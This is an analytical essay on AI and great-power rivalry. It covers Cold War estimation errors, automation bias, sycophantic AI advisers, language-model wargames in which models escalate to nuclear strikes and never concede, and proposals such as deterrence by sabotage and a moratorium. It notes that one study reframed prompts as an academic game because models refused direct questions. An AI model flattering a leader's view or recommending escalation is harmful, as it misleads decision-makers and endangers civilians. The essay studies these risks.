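Forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War, which Leopold Aschenbrenner uses as a model of technological superiority, were also too cautious. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution expected roughly 1,000 to 4,000 American deaths, and the Center for Defense Information warned of 10,000, but 148 Americans died in battle. Forecasters had underrated guided weapons and sensors and overrated the Iraqi army, and nobody can say exactly how much each mistake contributed to the error.

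After winning the 1991 Gulf War, the United States overestimated how well its new weapons had performed. The Pentagon claimed that F-117 stealth aircraft had hit their targets with 80 per cent of their bombs, but the Government Accountability Office found in 1997 that the records supported only 41 to 60 per cent.

### How the choice of cases shapes the lesson

Anyone can make leaders look foolish by collecting their most famous mistakes. A wrong estimate that led to an expensive programme is covered in books and congressional hearings, while a correct one is soon forgotten. Suppose that of 100 estimates of a rival's strength, 70 were about right, 20 too high and 10 too low. If historians write about half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones, readers will hear of 10 overestimates among 22 cases. They will conclude that governments overestimate their rivals about 45 per cent of the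 time, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

The September 1961 estimate that ended the missile gap also forecast that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. It put the number of medium-range launchers, most of them within reach of Europe, at 250 to 300, essentially the same as the agencies had estimated before the new evidence arrived. Few people who cite the gap mention that the agencies' earlier estimates were wildly wrong about ICBMs but, as far as the agencies could tell, about right for medium-range missiles.

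American forecasts then erred the other way, underestimating Soviet forces for years. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the 1960s with the actual totals, and found that the high end of the predicted range exceeded the actual total in only nine. In *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, Trachtenberg (2020) uses Wohlstetter's work to reject the idea that the United States drove the arms race. War on the Rocks describes other Cold War studies prompted by a worry that American policy relied too much on a simple picture of each side reacting to the other.

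Warnings against exaggeration can become outdated quickly too. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl called some talk of an "AI gap" with China frothy and pointed to American dominance in chips, research and talent, though they also advised against complacency. The United States has kept its lead, but less than three years later DeepSeek must have surprised many readers who had found this reassuring.

The cases are good evidence that rivalry can make a false estimate persist once budgets depend on it, but much weaker evidence that rivalry makes estimates worse on average. To test the second claim, researchers would have to collect every estimate from a given period, including the unremarkable ones, and compare years of intense competition with calmer ones. Wohlstetter's count comes closest to this, but it covers only one rival over about a decade.

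History is even less useful for judging whether people can control what they build. Leaders in these races misjudged the German programme, Soviet missiles, Japanese computers, space lasers and American intentions, but none had to judge whether a finished weapon would pursue aims of its own.

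## How AI advice affects judgement in a crisis

A leader who consults a language model in a crisis could mistake a repetition of their own suspicions for proof, as Soviet leaders did in Operation RYaN. Leaders may also accept a model's answer without checking it, and faster tools may leave them less time to think. Armed forces buy these tools partly to make better decisions than their opponents, so any damage to judgement reduces that advantage.

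### Accepting the machine's answer too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile crew near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after accepting their system's classification of it as an incoming missile. They had about a minute to decide. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

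*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested both tendencies in a survey of 9,000 adults. The samples were representative in the United States, Britain, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, but covered only city dwellers in China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

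People changed their answers more often when they thought the adviser had been thoroughly tested. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little experience trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among the most experienced. Few people were in that last group, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

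In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. On the easier tasks, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the survey group did so in 9 per cent. The paper's statistical model gives an estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group.

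Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is doubtful. If 236 cadets each did five easier tasks and received AI advice on about 44 per cent of them, there were about 520 trials with advice, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and cadets who kept their answer in those trials weren't rejecting advice.

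The lower error rate among cadets is some evidence that training helps, though the cadets were volunteers and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An office that wanted troops to use its software might therefore win their trust with a reassuring label alone.

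Better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with a system that is consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its users catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, leaving uncaught mistakes in 2 per cent of cases. If a better tool is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, but its users check less carefully and catch 30 per cent of the mistakes, uncaught mistakes remain in 2.8 per cent of cases.

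### An adviser that agrees

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, which leads to sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a response as sycophantic when the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the response moves towards that cue, and the model gives up independent judgement to do so. This definition excludes courtesy and genuine agreement.

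A president who tells a model "I think they're bluffing" gives it a cue to agree. *SWAY* (2026) cites research which found that models are more sycophantic after statements than after questions, and that speaking in the first person makes this worse, so "Are they bluffing?" is safer to ask. Other studies it cites found that sycophantic answers can make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Even a modest rise in confidence could be dangerous because, as in the earlier bargaining example, it can leave two governments with no settlement that both would accept.

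AI models don't always agree with the person they advise. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) put a model in the role of business adviser in 2,000 simulated cases, in which a superior proposed either to commit more money to an earlier investment or to follow a more rational plan. After bad results, the model never supported a superior who wanted to commit more. After good results, it did so in only 5.6 per cent of cases, but the paper's totals imply that it favoured committing more about 86 per cent of the time when the superior had proposed the other plan. The superior's opinion still strongly affected the advice, but by pushing the model towards the opposite view, and a leader can't rely on an adviser that behaves this way either.

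Nobody seems to have measured how sycophantic models affect senior officials in a crisis. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive the models' answers. People may also enjoy advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chatted with an AI system or another person, or got no advice, before making a decision. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed what they did when the choice had a real payoff. That choice was unrelated to war, however, and a president who has already half decided may be easier to sway than the participants were.

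### Less time to decide

When American spy planes found Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy and most of his advisers first leaned towards bombing them. After several days of argument, he chose a naval blockade. His brother Robert later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a much riskier course.

AI could give leaders more time to deliberate in a crisis. Suppose they have 24 hours to respond, and their staff need 20 of them to gather information and draft options. If AI cuts the staff work to two hours, the leaders have 22 hours to debate the options instead of four. But if the rival also uses AI and could now strike within six hours, they are back to four. The gain therefore depends on how both sides use the time they save. A government that expects the faster side to win has a strong reason to use it to act sooner. Faster targeting tools such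 as the Maven Smart System add to the pressure to do so.

This argument rests mostly on history and logic. The experiments that come closest to testing it put language models, rather than leaders, under deadlines.

### From the 2024 experiments to newer models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose among 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear choices were rare. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a rerun of the game in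 which two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced the escalation, so the instructions seem to have been partly responsible.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams of national security experts with simulations of the same teams by early OpenAI models. The experts, 107 in an early version of the study and 214 in a later one, played a two-move crisis between the United States and China with 21 possible actions. The people and the models agreed on about half of the actions. How aggressive the simulated teams were depended partly on whether the researchers had the model write out a discussion between players or simply list the team's decisions. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models could not reproduce how a player's background and preferences affect decisions. These are good reasons not to use such models as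 stand-ins for officials, but developers have long since replaced the models tested.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another and against copies of themselves in 21 games. Each model led a nuclear-armed state loosely based on a superpower of the early Cold War. Every turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, which didn't have to match the announcement. Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

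Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may be too high, because he counts every action at or above the level of a limited strike, and his scale puts two kinds of nuclear threat above that level. All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two, a rule that simulated accidents had pushed GPT-5.2's choice to a higher level, and in the third Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

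GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost every game against the other models, and its median peak escalation was 175, roughly the level of moving nuclear weapons forward, on a scale that ends at 1,000. With a deadline, the median rose to 900 and it won six of eight games. But the deadline games also had more alarming briefings. In one, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the briefings.

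Two studies from August 2026 tested models as advisers rather than decision-makers. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight American and Chinese models 151 expert-written scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could win a game immediately by destroying an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. Five models recommended destroying the opponent nearly every time.

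GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 chose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a crisis, from five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long game without a deadline | Limited nuclear strike or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | Limited nuclear strike or higher in every game |
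| Touchent | One recommendation in English, where launching always wins | Launch in 100% of answers |

Some of the difference arises because each game involves many decisions. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in about 47 per cent of games. The rules, the briefings and the build-up of earlier moves probably explain most of the rest.

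### What a simulated crisis can show

Payne's scoring rewards escalation. The side that chooses the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to how much more forceful it is, and a large enough gain wins the game. A model that never concedes may simply be playing well. In Touchent's game, launching a nuclear strike was always the winning move. In the prompt, he told the model that its leaders expected to win, and he didn't mention civilians. He presented the scenario as an academic game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike.

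The models also have nothing at stake, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear of nuclear war that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses models to test theories of international relations, doesn't claim that the models behave like leaders or states. The percentages in these studies are therefore poor estimates of how likely a real crisis is to turn nuclear.

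AI models can give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two aides could therefore put the same question to the same model and bring a president conflicting recommendations, each with a plausible explanation. But a model that answers consistently is not necessarily more restrained. Of the eight models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

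Details that should be irrelevant, such as language, can change the advice too. In one of Touchent's tests, when the side it was advising was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test he kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and in 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese.

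The country's name also affects the advice. Averaged over the models, Jensen and colleagues found a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it advised the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy or a stereotype from the training data. An analyst using the model to predict North Korea's next move would need to know which explanation is right.

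None of these experiments includes a leader who hears the advice and then decides. Seven of the nine nuclear states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues, so an AI adviser is more likely than an AI commander. A bad recommendation does harm only if someone accepts it, and the aircraft experiments suggest that most people reject most wrong advice on a simple visual task. Nobody knows whether they would also reject a well-written but wrong argument about a rival's intentions, which they can't check against a picture.

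### How AI could improve judgement

Leaders misjudged German physicists and Soviet missiles before they had AI advice. A model could make some of these errors less likely because it can read the whole file, argue the opponent's side on request and has no career to protect. In the earlier example, a leader with five reluctant advisers had a 27 per cent chance of hearing about a serious flaw in a plan. Adding a model that is as likely as an adviser to notice the flaw, independently of the others, and always reports it raises that chance to 49 per cent. If the model is as unlikely as the advisers to report a flaw it notices, the chance rises only to 31 per cent, so most of the benefit depends on avoiding sycophancy.

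There is some evidence that AI models can help test planners' assumptions. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame at George Mason University in which people from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI. The organisers gave the AI a simple set of weighted priorities and let it choose its moves each turn rather than follow a script. They found that it could keep up effective pressure on the human players. This makes it easier to practise against an opponent who doesn't do what planners hope. The wargame doesn't show that the AI behaved as Moscow would, or that the players made better decisions afterwards.

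*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked several models to assess the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in March while it was still going on. After damage to the Natanz nuclear site, the models tended, sensibly, to rate the use of a nuclear weapon as highly unlikely and nuclear threats as much more plausible. But some, including Gemini 3.1 Flash, overestimated how readily Iran would formally abandon its non-proliferation commitments. Leaders who relied on such advice could believe a crisis had escalated further than it had.

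The evidence that models widen the range of options is modest. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" added as a choice, and the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In arms control, all 14 of these answers proposed conditional cooperation, which was not on the original list. Such reminders could help a tired staff, even if a diplomat would already know these options.

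The most practical use of AI in a crisis may be catching factual errors. A model that compared the target database with recent satellite photographs might have flagged the school in Minab before the missile hit it. An analyst can check such a warning in minutes by looking at the photograph, but has no quick way to check a claim that the enemy will back down.

Users can get better advice by asking a question several times, in different words and without revealing their own view. If the answers conflict, they at least know not to rely on any one of them. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that automation bias falls most when a tool makes its users verify the answer independently. Verification takes up some of the time the tool has saved, and a staff with only minutes to respond would probably drop it first.

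## How rivals may respond, and the proposals for restraint

A country that races for superintelligence can expect its rivals to do more than race back. They may steal its models, or sabotage or bomb its data centres. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this problem *The Manhattan Trap*. Many supporters of racing believe that superintelligence would let its owner overpower every other state. If that is true and China's leaders believe it, they have as strong a reason to stop an American project as Americans have to finish it.

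### The trap and the ways out of it

The paper accepts two assumptions behind the race and works out what would follow. The first, which it doesn't argue for, is that whoever builds superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and put their survival first. A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might then risk a limited attack on the leader's data centres or chip factories, betting that the leader would not start a nuclear war over them. It would have to act before the leader finished the system.

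Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they aren't racing, and the main reason to hurry disappears. The state might hide its project, but that is difficult when the work needs huge data centres, a lot of electricity and well-known researchers. Or its rivals might hold off from attacking because they expect to win the race themselves, but then the race is very close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

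A state that avoided war and kept control of its system would still face a danger at home. The few people in charge of a system stronger than any army could defy Congress and the courts. A race adds to this danger because the government would build the system quickly and in secret. Americans who want to race to protect democracy from China would have to explain how American democracy would survive if the United States won.

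The argument works only against people who accept both assumptions. An official who wants better code-breaking and faster targeting, and doesn't expect to dominate the world, can ignore it. Fear also doesn't automatically lead to an attack. If nuclear deterrence survives AI, as James Fearon expects, it protects American data centres as well as American cities from large attacks. Chinese leaders might instead decide that the project will fail, or that they can copy it. The paper cites a war game in which the states in second place regularly attacked, but the game was built around a race to transformative AI, and real leaders may never believe in one.

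Katzke and Futerman's hope for cooperation rests on what they call a trust dilemma, in which each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, as in part of Roussel and colleagues' model. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, the printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended values clear.) The first row below uses these numbers, and the other two change them.

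| Value of holding back alone | Value of a mutual race | How likely a rival's restraint must be before a state should hold back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 11% |
| −20 | 1 | 72% |
| −20 | −20 | Any chance above zero |

A score of 0 seems mild for a state that has no superintelligence and faces a rival that does, since the paper counts this among the worst outcomes. The second row makes that outcome much worse, so the state needs strong evidence that its rival has stopped. The third row makes a mutual race just as disastrous, so almost any trust is enough. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether racing is nearly as dangerous as losing, and supporters and critics of the race disagree about that.

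### Matching, theft and sabotage

The mildest response is to spend more and try to keep up. China might not need to lead. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in Kreps and colleagues' volume that it could act as a "fast follower", letting American companies make the discoveries and then putting them to better use. Such a country would have little reason to attack the laboratories it hoped to learn from. But the race models predict the deepest cuts in safety when a follower stays close behind.

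Theft can make an attack less likely for a similar reason, since a government with spies inside the leading laboratory has less to fear from that laboratory. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the dilemma this creates for the leader. If rivals can steal its work, it loses its lead, but if it stops them, they may resort to force. Moving researchers and chips to a few guarded sites to prevent spying also makes them easier to bomb. In practice, the dilemma is less strict because security is a matter of degree. A leader could slow theft enough to keep some advantage without convincing rivals that they were about to be shut out permanently.

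A saboteur could corrupt training data, damage a cooling system or plant errors in the software that runs the chips. The victim might not notice, because large training runs often break down on their own. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while training its Llama 3 model in 2024. A government that expected sabotage could also mistake an ordinary fault for it.

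Open attack is the most dangerous response. Mueller's list of possible targets includes data centres, chip plants, power stations, researchers and even investors. The means include missiles, hacking and assassination. Governments have used or considered nearly all of these against nuclear programmes.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that sought sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, by secretly spoiling its training runs or physically damaging its data centres, so no state would try. Two other policies support the threat: keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and other dangerous users, and staying competitive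 so that no rival gets far ahead.

This is attractive because it needs no treaty or trust and uses abilities that the great powers partly have already. It could also restrain a government that was about to lose control of its own AI, because the danger to its rivals would give them a reason to step in.

The best-developed objections come from RAND. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of making a bid for dominance in any year. An intelligence agency detects 90 per cent of real bids but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. Only about 27 per cent of its alarms would be genuine, and a government that acted on all of them would mostly attack projects that posed no such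 threat.

A threat also works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. A missile launch is a single event that satellites can see, but Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps". If states drew the red line early, for example at data centres above a certain size, they would be threatening ordinary businesses, but if they waited until AI took over AI research, the project might be finished before anyone could respond. Mazarr points out that a state which got past the line unharmed could use its new AI to block the threatened attack. Outside RAND, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have raised similar doubts about unclear red lines and poor visibility.

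Mazarr's next objection is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is less conclusive, because a saboteur doesn't have to destroy an industry to delay one training run. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an attacker could slow American AI development without attacking the United States itself. But existing data centres would keep running, and a delay of a few months would only postpone the decision about whether to attack again.

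The most serious problem with deterrence by sabotage is escalation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) reviewed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* soon after it appeared, and Mazarr quotes their fear of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence rested on second-strike capability, so neither side gained by attacking first, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires both sides to stay ready to strike first, on evidence that will usually be ambiguous. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a prediction that states will try to sabotage one another than as a plan for keeping them at peace.

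### How likely a preventive attack is

In the closest historical case, American officials considered bombing China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, before it could build a weapon, and raised the idea with Moscow. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but each was a single site in a country without nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese AI industries are spread over many sites, and both countries can retaliate.

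In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war if it changed the balance of power as much as some technologists expect. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

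The second finding is surprising because most of the debate is about a laggard attacking out of desperation. One possible explanation is that a laggard would have to attack a strong rival on the basis of a forecast. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, might have better weapons because of it, and could see what it stood to lose. If so, the United States should worry about being tempted to attack after it wins the race, and not only about China attacking before then. A government that had raced for years to achieve dominance would find it hard to accept losing it within months.

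In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants imagined that China had reached AGI before any American company. How seriously they considered responses that might destabilise relations with China depended partly on how lasting and important they thought the first mover's advantage would be. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity were readier to recommend action against China's progress. The newsletter Import AI, in its account of the RAND work on preventive attack, notes that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI may become help them prepare, but may also make them readier to start a war over it.

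### Making an attack pointless or unattractive

Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into three approaches.

| Approach | What the state does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect and preempt | Defends, hides, hardens and duplicates its AI facilities, or strikes the attacker's forces first | It pays most of the cost in advance, and the attacker can choose whatever remains exposed |
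| Threaten and respond | Promises to retaliate | Rivals may not believe the threat after a small attack, and it is useless if nobody knows who attacked |
| Reassure and reward | Shares technology, shows what it is doing or leaves itself vulnerable | Rivals judge it by its past conduct, and it can withdraw its promises later |

Retaliation in kind would be a poor deterrent. If each side destroyed the other's best data centres, the country behind in the race would lose less than the leader and might welcome the exchange. Mueller therefore expects that a country would have to threaten more than the attacker's AI industry, which makes the threat more frightening but harder to believe.

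Reassurance matters because a state deciding whether to attack compares war with the future it expects if it doesn't. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941, though it was unlikely to win, partly because its leaders found the alternative intolerable. Chinese leaders who expected an American monopoly on AGI might reason the same way. Washington could offer them joint research or a share of the benefits, but Mueller thinks that actions matter more than words and that racing hard to win makes any such offer less convincing.

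The three approaches also conflict with one another. A country can't both protect its data centres fully and leave them exposed as a sign of good faith, and forces strong enough to punish an attacker can look like preparations for a first strike. Mueller finds that a few measures create almost no such conflict. Spare capacity and backup sites threaten nobody, and better tracing of secret attacks helps with both defence and retaliation. However, most of the American AI industry is private, and companies may refuse to pay for protection against an event they think will never happen.

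*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a policy based on resilience. The name recalls the Cold War idea of riding out an attack, or absorbing the first blow and still being able to respond. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy is meant to prevent disaster whenever AGI arrives and whoever builds it first, so the United States would not try to win the race or slow it down.

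Its main advantage is that Washington could start without Chinese consent or a correct forecast. It would fail if a rival's AI produced new weapons faster than American engineers could develop defences against them. It also does little about the risk of an accident in an American laboratory, because it does not slow development. And it conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. If American data centres could survive any attack, China could no longer stop an American bid for dominance, and might feel pressure to act before the protection was complete.

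Mazarr's own plan, "Resilient Equilibrium", is meant to ease that pressure by adding promises to the protection. The United States and China would each formally commit not to attack the other's AI development, watch each other closely, and keep up in research so that neither felt desperate. He admits there is too little trust for promises alone to work. He also expects a series of separate dangers, such as AI-assisted terrorism and systems that cause harm on their own, rather than one sudden shift in power. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is consistent with that expectation. If AI did reach a sudden threshold, his plan would depend on the two countries' defences being good enough to gain time.

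### A cartel of states and companies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' volume, explain why ordinary arms control is difficult for AI. Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating but not so much that they learn military secrets. This was manageable for nuclear power, because a visit to a reactor reveals little about an army's tanks or aircraft. AI falls into what they call a "dead zone", because its military and civilian versions look almost identical and both are built into so many other systems that checking one means exposing the rest. They therefore consider the idea of an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, fundamentally flawed.

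One proposal is that states make military uses of AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI. Military systems could carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or separate networks, and keep a record of their reasoning that auditors could follow. Rockets offer a precedent. In the early 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Later they put missiles in remote underground silos to protect them and kept space launchers above ground to carry heavier loads. These choices also made it easy to tell the two apart.

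Under one proposal, which Vaynman and Volpe call a cartel, a small group of leading states and companies would set the rules and withhold military AI from countries that refused to accept them. Vaynman and Volpe give three reasons why companies might join. Buyers sometimes pay more for certified goods, such as timber. Exclusion can be expensive, and the American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it could have lost $600 million a year by staying outside. Governments can also provide help that companies can't provide themselves, such as the customs checks that keep smuggled diamonds off the market.

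Current policy, however, favours civilian models, as shown by Hegseth's 30-day rule and the PLA's requests for tools based on DeepSeek. Both armed forces are saving time and money by using the same AI as everyone else. A rule requiring separate military systems would end those savings, and anyone could adapt a published model without adding the watermark.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their cartel can work only if cheating brings a small and short-lived advantage, the first state to reach AGI can't use it to eliminate its rivals, and the rules don't force companies to reveal important secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes almost the opposite of the second condition. A cartel might therefore suit a long competition over ordinary military AI, but it would offer no protection in the situation that advocates of racing fear most, in which a rival reaches AGI first and can use it to eliminate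 other states.

### A mutual moratorium

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to Roussel and colleagues, 64 per cent of Americans in the institute's polling said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that the United States would hand China an enormous advantage by stopping alone. That is a good argument against a one-sided pause, but it does not settle whether both countries could stop together. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

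Each country would first need a way to check that the other had stopped. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of *The Manhattan Trap*, suggests having intelligence agencies watch for new data centres and unusual electricity use, having auditors check what the computers are doing, and building features into the chips to help enforce the rules. *The Manhattan Trap* also includes whistleblowers. The process would begin with talks between officials and technical experts, and an international agency might follow.

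Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is likely to fail. They think a ban on superintelligence is more realistic because a project to build it would stand out from civilian work and no economy depends on it yet. But the leading laboratories are trying to build it by improving the same models they sell to the public, in the same data centres, so inspectors may have no separate project to look for.

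A treaty could limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, but better training methods would soon make the limit too high. Suppose the two countries set it at a tenth of what superintelligence would require, and better methods then halved the requirement every year. After a little more than three years, a developer could train superintelligence without exceeding the limit. The paper concedes that cheaper training, or training spread over many sites, would make a ban harder to monitor.

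A moratorium also needs a way to deal with cheating. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman hope that fear of restarting the race would be enough to deter cheating. If it weren't, the treaty would rely on the same threats as deterrence by sabotage. But it would at least have set the red line in advance, which would remove one of the main objections to those threats.

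Support for a pause has grown in unexpected places. On 22 November 2026, Wang, who co-wrote the sabotage proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, said in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA. He called for researchers to leave their "default path" but, in VOA's account, did not ask for a ban. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a ban. Trump, by contrast, said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month that the United States opposed any international regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

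### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its summary of their meeting.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue",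 according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Despite its American name, the dialogue covers AI generally and sets no limits on superintelligence.

The channel could be useful if a fault looked like an attack. If a large data centre in Texas failed and American officials suspected sabotage, they could ask Beijing about it before responding. But a guilty government would deny responsibility, and the other side might not answer at all. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon.

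Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the September summit, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing such methods could make both countries' systems safer without revealing how to build them, though a test for hacking ability can also show a rival which abilities to develop.

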